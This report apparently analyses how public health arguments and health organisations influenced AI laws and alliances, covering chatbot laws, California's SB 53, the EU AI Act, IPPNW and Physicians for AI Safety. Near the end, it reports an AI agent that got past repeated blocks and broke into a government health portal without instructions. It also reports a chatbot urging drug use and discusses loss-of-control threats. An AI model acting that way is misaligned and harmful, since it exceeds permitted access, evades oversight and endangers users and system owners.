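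Sunstein's objection applies again if advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, for instance by helping to stop an engineered pandemic. Allowing AI and restricting it would then both carry some risk of irreversible harm, so a rule against irreversible harm would give no basis for choosing between them.

The other reply is to regulate medical tools separately from frontier development. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that used AI by May 2024, as *Certified Safe* notes, so most medical AI already has its own approval process. Stein and Dunlop's plan would keep that process and add another for foundation models. A pause in foundation model approvals would delay some medical products, because companies increasingly build them on general models. But hospitals could keep using the versions that regulators had already approved. Patients would have to wait for the next model's improvements,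 which is a much smaller loss than going without AI.

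## Which laws took up the health argument

Lawmakers have relied on the health argument much more for chatbots than for frontier AI. In 2025 Illinois, New York and California enacted laws to protect people's mental health from chatbots, although bereaved parents probably did more than health organisations to bring them about. California and New York also enacted laws on the most capable models, and the European Union's AI Act lists health among the things it protects. But the frontier provisions in these laws came mainly from people worried about catastrophe.

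### What psychologists asked for

The American Psychological Association (APA, 2025), the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States, published two advisories on AI that year. The June advisory covered adolescents, defined as people aged 10 to 25, and warned against repeating "the same harmful mistakes made with social media" (quoted in EducationHQ's *Guardrails an AI must to avoid repeat of social media pitfalls*). Most teenagers were using social media before researchers could say much about its effects, so the APA wanted companies and governments to consider young people's safety early in AI's development.

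The November advisory covered chatbots and wellness apps that people use for their mental health. The American Psychological Association (APA) noted that these are cheap and easy to access, but that companies did not design most of them to give clinical advice. Many lack scientific validation, adequate safety protocols and regulatory approval. The APA addressed its recommendations to parents, teachers and developers as well as policymakers.

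Both advisories came too late to have prompted the earliest laws. New York enacted its rules on companion chatbots in May 2025, and the Illinois legislature had passed its bill on AI therapy by the end of that month. California's governor signed that state's chatbot law a month before the November advisory.

Early in 2025, however, the APA had already asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. In September the commission ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children. Five days later the APA's chief of psychology testified before a US Senate subcommittee (Prinstein (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*). Parents whose children had died by suicide also spoke at the hearing, so it is hard to say whose evidence mattered more.

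On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the agency had yet authorised. Committee members considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, and how the risks would change if people could buy it without a prescription or if children used it. The committee can only advise the FDA, and it was discussing products whose makers claim to treat an illness.

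That leaves out the chatbots most people use. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026), which summarizes an expert panel held that January, notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not federally regulated. Yet 13% of people under 18 and 22% of adults have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The panel doubted that the federal government could ever write rules flexible enough to keep up, which leaves regulation to a patchwork of state laws.

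One of the panellists, the psychiatrist John Torous, said researchers had no list of the harms chatbots cause and no standard way to measure them. A legislator who wants to act therefore has very little evidence about which rule would help.

### Three state laws

| State | What the law requires | Enforcement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and support, but not to treat clients | Fines of up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
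| New York | Companion chatbots must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them every three hours that they are not talking to a person | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | In force since November 2025 |
| California | Companies need a protocol for suicidal users, extra protections for minors and, later, yearly reports to the state | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since January 2026, with reports from July 2027 |

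Illinois extended the old rule that only licensed people may practise a health profession. Unlike drug approval, the law depends on who provides the therapy, not on whether it works. A chatbot that did better than human therapists in a large trial would still be illegal there as a substitute for a therapist. Such a result is no longer far-fetched. In a trial of 210 adults that Dartmouth College researchers published in March 2025, a purpose-built therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression more than a waiting list did. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, and Vaile Wright of the APA told the academy's panel that clinically validated chatbots did not exist yet.

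The Illinois law also does little for a teenager who confides in a general chatbot that nobody advertises as therapy. New York and California deal with that case by regulating companion chatbots, which are those that can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user.

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's law, Senate Bill 243. *SB 243* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the July 2025 version of the bill, which was considerably stricter than the final one. Companies would have had to count how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject first, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance. The bill would also have barred chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing.

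Industry groups objected that audits and reports would add significant costs without much benefit to users. Legislators dropped the audits and the rule on rewards in September. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had backed the bill, then withdrew its support.

The remaining requirements are closer to public health surveillance than anything else in American AI law. According to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, companies must report their crisis notifications to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal users. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and requires the office to publish data from the reports.

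But the reports can include only the items the law lists, and the number of users is not one of them. Suppose a company referred users to a crisis line 50,000 times in a year. With a million users, that would be one referral for every 20 people, which would be alarming. With 100 million users, it would be one for every 2,000. An epidemiologist who had only the report could not tell which was the case. If referrals rose the next year, the epidemiologist also could not tell whether more users were in distress or the company had become better at noticing them.

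Better detection can also reduce users' privacy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive information about users' mental health. Doctors who report infectious diseases face a similar conflict between privacy and surveillance, but they report to a health department under confidentiality rules developed over decades.

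### Who persuaded the legislators

Statutes rarely name their sources, but California legislative staff publish a footnoted analysis of each bill, which makes influence easier to trace. In the July analysis, Padilla makes a health argument, stating that AI poses "grave risks to our health and safety" and calling companion chatbots "uniquely addictive".

The July analysis draws its evidence mainly from news organisations, computer science papers and websites. None of its 21 footnotes cites a medical journal or a health organisation. One of the papers describes a test in which a chatbot advised a fictional taxi driver, who was trying to give up methamphetamine, to take "a small hit" to get through the week. The longest passages in the analysis recount three cases from lawsuits and the press, including the suicides of a Belgian father and of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida.

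California's branches of the paediatricians' and child psychiatrists' associations both registered in favour of SB 243, alongside technology campaign groups. The state Senate's health committee had approved the bill 8–0 in April, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). But no outside organisation sponsored it, and little, if any, of its text seems to have been proposed by a medical body.

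Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, had a much closer connection to the bill. She sued the company behind his chatbot in October 2024, and Padilla introduced the bill three months later. The trade publication Government Technology reports that she frequently appeared with him to promote it. It also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion and 21% used one a few times a week. Padilla wrote to his colleagues on 27 August 2025, the day after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. The letter, published by the California State Senate (2025), bases its argument on Adam's and Sewell's deaths.

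In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general added to the pressure with a letter warning AI companies that they would hold the companies responsible for harming children. The bill had already passed one chamber, so the letter could not have prompted it, though it may have helped the bill pass the second.

An older campaign over social media probably made legislators more open to the health argument about AI. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. That October, dozens of states sued Meta, alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed children with addictive features. Legislators were already used to treating an online product as a danger to health. The advisory came out in the same month as the *BMJ Global Health* paper, but it was part of a separate argument that had been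 going on for years.

This is strong evidence that a health argument entered California law, but much weaker evidence that health organisations put it there. A parent who says a chatbot contributed to her son's death is making an argument about health, whether or not a doctor agrees. New York is harder to judge because its legislature passed the companion rules as part of the state budget, which left much less of a record than a separate bill would have.

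Health professionals had a clearer role in Illinois, where the state branch of the National Association of Social Workers backed the law, but they also had an interest in it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, the state's licensing department said it would protect patients from unqualified AI products and protect the jobs of thousands of mental health workers. Both motives can be sincere, but a law meant only to protect patients might have allowed AI therapy that had passed a trial.

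In May 2026 the International Association for Suicide Prevention and three partners complained that AI rules did not yet adequately reflect the evidence on suicide prevention (EIN Presswire's *Global Health Leaders Call for Suicide Prevention to be Embedded in AI* (2026)). They wanted governments to treat chatbot design as a public health issue. The academy's panel had also suggested measures that go beyond California's law, such as limiting how long a person can talk to a chatbot, or resetting its memory daily so that dangerous ideas have less time to build up.

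The California Senate passed a follow-up bill on children's safety 39–0, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it in *SB 1119* (2026) that July. In February 2026, the Oregon Senate's committee on early childhood and behavioural health took up a bill on companion chatbots. McLean (2026), an independent researcher in education and human development, supported the Oregon bill in *Written Testimony*.

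Chatbot laws also have some political protection that frontier laws lack. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. He asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override those laws but leave state child safety protections in place.

### Tobacco and the California report

California's work on frontier AI began with Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down, and it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three experts to lead a study. Their working group published the final version,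 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025.

Like the doctors in 2023, the group had to assess some harms that had never happened. It argued that good evidence includes models, simulations and historical comparisons as well as recorded injuries. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause severe or irreversible harm, but still recommended acting. This is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle, although none of the report's eight key principles mentions precaution.

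Tobacco is one of its three main historical comparisons. The others are the early internet, whose designers left security problems that became very hard to fix, and oil companies that knew about climate change. In the 1950s cigarette companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, although their own studies had confirmed the danger. When the first warning appeared on American packets in 1966, it said only that smoking "may be hazardous". The companies had lobbied against stronger wording and opposed a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually exposed them and ended in a 1998 settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

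Bommasani and colleagues conclude from this history that governments should require AI companies to disclose their own risk assessments and let outsiders verify them. They are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. They also argue that disclosure would help honest companies, because customers and courts could tell them apart from careless ones.

Public health therefore gave the report one of its best arguments for transparency, but health professionals seem to have had little to do with it. The authors thank early readers from computer science, economics, engineering, information, law and public policy, but mention nobody from medicine. They also name 24 reviewers of the draft, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, none of them listed with a medical or public health affiliation. Computer scientists had already compared AI companies with cigarette makers, so the comparison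 could easily have reached the working group without help from health professionals.

The recommendation on reporting harm has a similar history. The working group calls it "adverse event reporting" and explains that the term comes from medical and public health monitoring, such as the American system for reporting reactions to vaccines. But the recommendation built on the proposal from the president's AI advisory committee, and some of the same people wrote both. It also drew on reporting systems for aircraft and computer security. The group advised starting with a narrow set of harms, making reporting compulsory for developers and voluntary for users, and widening the definition later.

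### From the report to Senate Bill 53

Wiener rewrote a more modest bill, Senate Bill 53, to incorporate many of the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) said the law built on the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also credits the working group in its opening findings.

The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new model when they release it. Every developer the law covers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks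 if they report a serious danger.

*SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the working group's lesson from the cigarette companies to explain why developers should have to publish reports on their models. This is strong evidence that policymakers took up the public health argument, because an official document gives it as a reason for a specific provision.

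The evidence that the history changed what the law contains is weaker. Wiener's 2024 bill had already included written safety protocols, redacted copies for the public, whistleblower protection and a duty to report safety incidents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that published the 2023 statement on extinction, among that bill's sponsors. Companies' own practices were another source of the law's contents. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener said the new bill would turn voluntary commitments into law, and Anthropic, which supported it, said much the same. The tobacco comparison provided a persuasive reason for disclosures that AI safety groups had already proposed and several companies were already making.

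The legislature also dropped most of the medical vocabulary. The working group had written that "adverse event reporting systems enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of AI". The legislature's findings repeat this almost exactly, but replace "adverse event" with "incident". Reports go to emergency managers, not the health department. The phrase "public health or safety" remains in the whistleblower protections, where it is standard legal wording. The findings also warn of the dangers of AI built without "reasonable precaution", but that is ordinary legal language for taking care and does not specify who should bear the burden of proof.

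The law takes its idea of harm from the catastrophe side of the debate. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

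If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in different towns over a year, a health department would treat them as a serious outbreak. The suicides would not meet the law's definition of a catastrophe because they were separate incidents, but 60 deaths at once from a biological weapon made with an AI's help would meet it. The law does cover one kind of smaller harm, since a developer must report losing control of a model if that kills or injures even one person.

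Who supported the bill also suggests where it came from. Its three sponsors were Encode (a youth-led AI policy group), the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The committee lists more than 50 other supporters, including the Future of Life Institute, several other AI safety groups, trade unions and parents' organisations, but no medical or public health association. Paediatricians and child psychiatrists had registered support for the chatbot bill with the same committee two months earlier, so they were evidently following AI legislation. They may have considered frontier models outside their expertise, or nobody may have asked them to support the bill.

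The committee's staff drew on the scientific literature about pathogens, as the report did. They described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Preventing an engineered pandemic would be an enormous gain for public health, but the staff cited researchers on AI and biosecurity, who had been making that case for years.

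By September 2025 California legislators had weakened this law through compromise as well. They kept the disclosure requirements but removed compulsory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The audits were the part most relevant to the tobacco comparison, because Bommasani and colleagues had stressed that disclosure alone was not enough when a company could distort the evidence. The Office of Emergency Services is due to start publishing yearly summaries of incidents in January 2027, so there is no official data yet on whether the reporting works.

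### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same model but leaves out the tobacco history. The state legislature passed it on 12 June 2025 (Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025)), five days before California's final report. Bommasani and colleagues mention that New York and Illinois were already considering bills of this kind. Developers would have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires.

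Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's Senate Bill 53. The maximum fine for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It mainly addresses mass death, injury or damage caused by weapons or by AI acting on its own. Its best-known scientific supporters, Hinton and Bengio, are computer scientists who have warned about extinction. The act's resemblance to Senate Bill 53 is strong evidence that its publication and incident-reporting requirements did not depend on lessons from public health.

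The European Union's AI Act at first appears to be a much stronger example of public health's influence. Its first article lists "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims. Developers of high-risk systems must assess dangers to health before sale and report incidents that seriously harm a person's health.

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already included the promise to protect health, because the Union's founding treaties require the Commission to aim for a high level of protection whenever it proposes market rules that concern health, safety, the environment or consumers. Similar language appears in European laws on toys and machinery.

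The act's rules for general-purpose models are a fairer test, because negotiators added them later. The most capable of these models count as posing "systemic risk", which the act defines partly by their foreseeable negative effects on public health. This wording most likely comes from the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, although it became law after the *BMJ Global Health* paper was published. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess systemic risks, including "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public health, and the AI Act uses nearly the same phrase.

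The AI Act's more detailed explanation of systemic risk uses the language of AI safety. The preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of control over systems that do not follow human intentions. The code of practice that tells companies how to comply, published in July 2025, requires them to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bengio helped lead the drafting of its safety chapter. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Protecting health is one of the Act's official purposes, but AI safety researchers had far more influence on what the makers of frontier models have to test for.

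### The doctors' paper and its moratorium

No government has adopted the moratorium on self-improving AGI that Federspiel and colleagues called for in 2023. California, New York and the European Union all allow companies to keep developing more capable models if they document the risks. California came closest to a moratorium with a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed.

The doctors' other main demand was to prohibit certain types and uses of AI, and governments have prohibited some. Illinois banned AI therapists. The AI Act bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm, as well as social scoring, which the doctors' paper criticised at length. The 2021 proposal for the Act already included versions of both bans, two years before the paper came out.

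The two California committee analyses cite dozens of sources, but neither cites the *BMJ Global Health* article. To explain Senate Bill 53, a frontier AI law, legislative staff instead cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, published three weeks after the article, and quoted the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks. These are only two documents from one state, so other officials may have used the doctors' paper.

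### Do health messages win support for regulation?

If health messages persuade the public, legislators might respond to them without citing any health source. For more than a decade, climate researchers have tested whether such messages persuade people, with mixed results.

In *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012), Myers, Nisbet and colleagues randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read a news article about climate change as a threat to the environment, to public health or to national security. The health version was the most likely to produce emotions consistent with support for action, especially hope, though people who feel hopeful may still not support a particular law. The national security version may have backfired by angering people who already doubted climate change.

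*Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments, with 1,675 participants in total, that justified emissions cuts by the climate risks avoided or by other benefits, including better health. The alternative justifications did not reliably raise support. In a larger experiment by Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), with about 7,500 people in five countries, health and environmental messages both increased support for climate policy, as did positive wording. Since the environmental message also worked, the result is not evidence that health has a special advantage.

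There is no good equivalent study of whether health messages make people favour AI regulation. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with immediate harms, but they did not test a health message or ask which message made people favour regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that risks to children and jobs mobilised people more than the risk of extinction did. Children's safety overlaps with health, especially after the suicides linked to chatbots, but people may react to the mention of children more than to anything medical.

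A proper test would describe the same AI law to everyone but vary the reason given for it. Half might read that the law would prevent suicides and illness, and half that it would prevent a catastrophe. The researchers should also vary whether a doctor or a computer scientist gave the reason, since trust in doctors could produce the same effect as a health message. To reliably detect a rise in support from 60% to 65%, they would need almost 1,500 people in each comparison group. Researchers have already run several larger experiments on attitudes to AI, so the main obstacle is that nobody has made this one a priority.

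## Alliances between health groups and AI safety groups

More than 50 organisations supported California's frontier AI law in committee, but none was a medical association. Doctors and AI safety researchers have worked together more closely on nuclear and biological weapons, where each side knows things the other does not. But much of that contact has been between individuals, and the best-funded partnership began years before doctors started campaigning about AI.

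### Nuclear weapons

In January 2025 IPPNW held a webinar on AI in nuclear weapons systems with two other Nobel Peace Prize winners: the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which IPPNW had started, and Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work on disarmament. IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, among the speakers. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs IPPNW's board and co-wrote the 2023 paper, also spoke. Hinton and Leahy are among the best-known people warning that AI could cause extinction, but speaking at the webinar did not commit them to anything, and no AI safety group helped to organise it.

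IPPNW made the work more permanent that October by setting up a working group on AI at its world congress in Nagasaki. The congress drew 352 delegates from more than 35 countries, according to *Insights and Advocacy from the 2025 IPPNW Nagasaki World Congress* (2025) by Medact, IPPNW's British affiliate.

The working group coordinates a campaign demanding that the nine nuclear-armed states keep AI out of the systems that command their weapons, and that nobody treat nuclear power as the answer to AI's need for electricity. Neither demand would limit how capable an AI system could become. A company could build the self-improving AGI that Federspiel and colleagues wanted to halt in 2023 and power it with gas without violating either demand.

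IPPNW had never adopted the 2023 paper's demands, so its narrower ones were not a retreat. They fit its founding rule of dealing only with nuclear war. They also rest on better evidence, since there are records of nuclear false alarms but none of an AGI escaping human control. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. IPPNW argues that humanity has survived such false alarms partly because people disregarded protocol, and that AI would speed up warfare and leave leaders even less time to think.

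Some of IPPNW's leaders have weakened the case for the first demand. James Muller, an American cardiologist who helped found IPPNW, said in a July 2026 speech that the fusion of AI with nuclear weapons "cannot be stopped" and that abolishing the weapons was the only solution (Muller, 2026, *Humanity…must summon the moral courage to prevail against the danger*). If he is right, it is too late to tell governments to keep AI out of nuclear command. The demand is easier to defend as a temporary limit on the most dangerous use. For example, an army might already use AI to sort satellite images but still leave the decision to launch to people.

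### The Rome Declaration

Muller was speaking at the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, held at the Pope's summer estate in Castel Gandolfo from 14 to 16 July 2026. IPPNW and an existing assembly of Nobel laureates against nuclear war initiated the meeting, and the Vatican hosted it. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes Pugwash as an organising partner. Two months earlier, Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about AI.

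More than 200 people took part. The Catholic news site Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) counts 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organisations among them. Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026) reports that experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended.

The participants' final text, the Rome Declaration, goes much further on AI than IPPNW does. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) calls for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development", supported by verification and by internal and external evaluations. It says developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models depart from them. It also says no organisation should start "fully-automated recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves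 without human help, unless it can monitor and stop the process.

That last condition is weaker than the 2023 moratorium, because a developer with a working off switch could go ahead even if governments had not regulated the work. Experts disagree about whether an off switch would work on a system more capable than its makers, so much would depend on who tested the switch.

The declaration is also weaker than IPPNW's own position on nuclear command, because its participants asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI, and most governments would describe their own integration as careful.

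Partners in a coalition often advertise the demands they care about most. IPPNW helped bring about a meeting that endorsed one of the main aims of AI safety campaigners, but then did little to promote that aim. Its press release, *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), quotes the demand to eliminate nuclear weapons and warns about AI in command systems, but leaves out the slowdown and the limit on self-improvement.

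The health argument had almost no part in the declaration, which does not contain the word "health". The participants mentioned mass job loss, as the doctors had in 2023, but they put it beside sharper economic competition between nuclear-armed states and did not mention unemployed people becoming ill. A shared fear of nuclear war brought physicians and AI experts together. IPPNW's record of campaigning against nuclear war is probably why doctors were among the organisers at all.

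It is too early to judge the results. Clarke reports that the participants recognised the need for urgent follow-up. Clarke also quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the declaration's practical value would depend on what governments and developers did next. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their request resembles the slowdown the laureates had called for two weeks earlier, but the timing is weak evidence of influence because people inside the companies had their own reasons to worry.

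The assembly helped IPPNW restore the cross-border ties its campaign once depended on. Kirill Zykov, an IPPNW leader from Russia, attended, and the American embassy to the Holy See planned to send an observer. *Vital Signs* (2026), IPPNW's newsletter, also reports efforts to revive dialogue in China, which had no author on the 2023 paper. Nearly 75% of IPPNW's funding comes from individuals, whom it asks for money to prevent nuclear war. This is probably another reason it keeps its demands on AI narrow.

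### Armitage's plan for a medical coalition

In May 2025, the British family doctor Richard Armitage complained that his profession was ignoring AGI, and that September he published a plan for changing this. He wanted health professionals to form a coalition that would study AI's effects on health as rigorously as IPPNW had studied nuclear weapons. Its members would investigate how automation affects mental health, how misinformation changes patients' behaviour and how much AGI could add to biological threats, then explain the findings to politicians and the public.

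Under the plan, AI researchers would keep working on how to control advanced systems, and doctors would explain the concrete health effects of abstract risks. For example, a computer scientist might show that an AI agent can get past a hospital's access controls, and a doctor could then explain what would happen on a ward if the agent altered laboratory results. Doctors are also experienced in communicating risk, but the coalition would be only as persuasive as the computer scientists behind it.

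Armitage has since published or prepared papers on several parts of the plan. One, in *Global Public Health* in 2026, argued for treating near-term AI risks as a public health problem. Another that year examined how frontier models recognise illnesses caused by bioterrorism. A third, for *BMJ Global Health*, calls for public health specialists to collaborate with existential risk researchers.

Armitage had already made that connection. Manifund's *AI risk literacy for clinicians*, a funding proposal on a website for charitable projects, lists him as a master's student at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The proposal is also the clearest evidence of AI safety donors funding a health professional. He asked for $50,000 over 18 months and received $10,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder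 of Skype, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

The project consists of a survey of what health workers know about catastrophic risks from AI, a free online course of two to four hours, and a newsletter. Armitage hopes for 500 to 1,000 survey responses and would accept 200. With 200, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether most health workers have thought about the subject. The larger problem is that those who already worry about AI are more likely to answer, and more responses would not correct that.

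### Physicians for AI Safety

Armitage and two other doctors, Esha Khurana and Erik Jentzen, launched Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. Khurana is a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh, and Jentzen is a German physician who works in Basel. Any physician or medical student can sign the group's one-sentence statement.

In *Physicians for AI Safety*, Armitage (2026) and his co-founders cite a recent incident in their appeal to colleagues. On 24 September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had broken into a government portal for health statistics in June. The agent had met repeated blocks and found ways around them. The founders report that OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian agency in September, by email to a public inbox. They call it the first publicly reported case of an AI agent breaching a government system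 without instructions to do so.

The incident gave doctors a recorded case of an AI system evading controls to reach health data, which the 2023 paper had lacked. As far as anyone knows, it harmed no patients, and officials do not believe the agent saw personal information. The founders argue that the same behaviour directed at prescribing systems or monitors would endanger patients. That is a much shorter chain of events than the one from today's AI to extinction, and a hospital could test part of it.

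The group based its statement closely on the one the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The table shows the two side by side.

| Part of the sentence | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Physicians for AI Safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | "Mitigating" | "Preventing" |
| About what | "the risk of extinction" | "severe harm" |
| Source and importance | "from AI should be a global priority" | The same |
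| Comparison | "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" | "alongside pandemics and nuclear war" |

Twelve of the doctors' 15 words appear in the same order in the 2023 statement. This is very strong evidence of borrowing, and Armitage had quoted the statement in both of his 2025 articles.

The three new words are "preventing severe harm". Preventing harm means stopping it from happening, while mitigating a risk means reducing it. Doctors have argued about nuclear war in terms of prevention since 1962. "Severe harm" covers any harm worse than minor injuries. A psychiatrist worried about suicidal teenagers and a virologist worried about engineered pandemics could both sign the statement, even if they considered extinction by AI far-fetched.

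Because the wording is so broad, a long list of signatures would not show how many doctors fear extinction. In medicine, "severe harm" can mean a disabling injury to one patient. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests something much larger, but signatories do not have to say which they mean. The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, has made the title of its one-sentence statement more specific, changing it from *Statement on AI Risk* to *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*.

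The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to see how many others shared it. The doctors' statement, modelled on the Center's, is short for the same reason. Armitage wrote in a recruiting letter that doctors could sign without endorsing "any particular forecast or policy". *Physicians For AI Safety* (Deaton, 2026), a post on an Iowa political blog, reproduces the letter. Like the Center's statement, the doctors' statement therefore commits nobody to any measure.

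Armitage and his co-founders are more specific in the article that accompanies the statement. They oppose the use of advanced AI systems that "lack proven safeguards against harm", which puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread statement did in 1998. They also want independent evaluations, public reports of safety incidents, and urgent national and international rules, all of which AI safety groups had long supported. People who signed the one-sentence statement have not endorsed any of these positions.

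The founders describe the group as independent, and their article names no partner organisation and gives no number of signatures. The signatory they mentioned in the recruiting letter was Ira Helfand, an American doctor and former co-president of IPPNW. His support links the group to the movement that inspired its founders, but it is not an endorsement by IPPNW.

Deaton reported that six prominent physician organisations had joined the statement. This appears to be a mistake. Six American medical organisations issued a separate joint statement that week, about AI in the consulting room.

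Physicians for AI Safety has begun by collecting names rather than publishing research. The Boston doctors who preceded it published estimates of casualties in 1962 and then asked for action, an order that worked for them. Armitage's plan likewise put research at the centre of the coalition. Members of the new group could still do the research, and the simplest start might be to use the method of the 1962 papers to estimate casualties from a cyberattack on the records and monitors of one named hospital.

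### Health security researchers

A much better-funded partnership had already formed around biological risk. Health security researchers study how to prevent and withstand natural and deliberate epidemics. Many work at institutions such as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which began in 1998 under Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox.

These researchers and AI safety groups share a major donor. Open Philanthropy, an American grant maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave the Johns Hopkins centre $16 million in 2017 and the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022. Its staff chose both causes because they wanted to prevent global catastrophes. The staff of organisations that share a donor often know each other and attend the same meetings, but this does not prove that the organisations work together.

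In 2025 the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, jointly published a test of how well AI models answer practical questions in virology. The best model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took part, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty. The two groups shared a specific demand, that developers test models for dangerous biological knowledge, and some AI companies have since used SecureBio's tests to assess new models before release.

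That is a more concrete result than the nuclear partnership has achieved so far. It required both groups, because SecureBio's scientists could write questions that only a specialist should be able to answer, and AI researchers knew how to test models on them fairly. The companies also had a reason to cooperate, since a reputable outside test could reassure governments without preventing the companies from selling a product.

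The AI safety side used the language of public health from the start. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks pointed out that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and argued for putting guardrails on AI before it caught people off guard. The 2023 statement's signatories included pandemic scientists.

None of this depended on the doctors who published in *BMJ Global Health* that month. Health security researchers came to AI through work on biological weapons and emergency planning. They usually address governments and laboratories, and seldom argue that every doctor has a duty to campaign. The partnership is strong evidence that health expertise is useful to AI safety groups, but it does little to show that the health framing attracted that expertise.

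### Rights campaigners and the 2023 summit

Many health and human rights campaigners have kept their distance from AI safety groups. The division became public in Britain in autumn 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments and AI companies to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling the event a "missed opportunity". The signatories included Amnesty International and large trade union federations from Britain and the United States.

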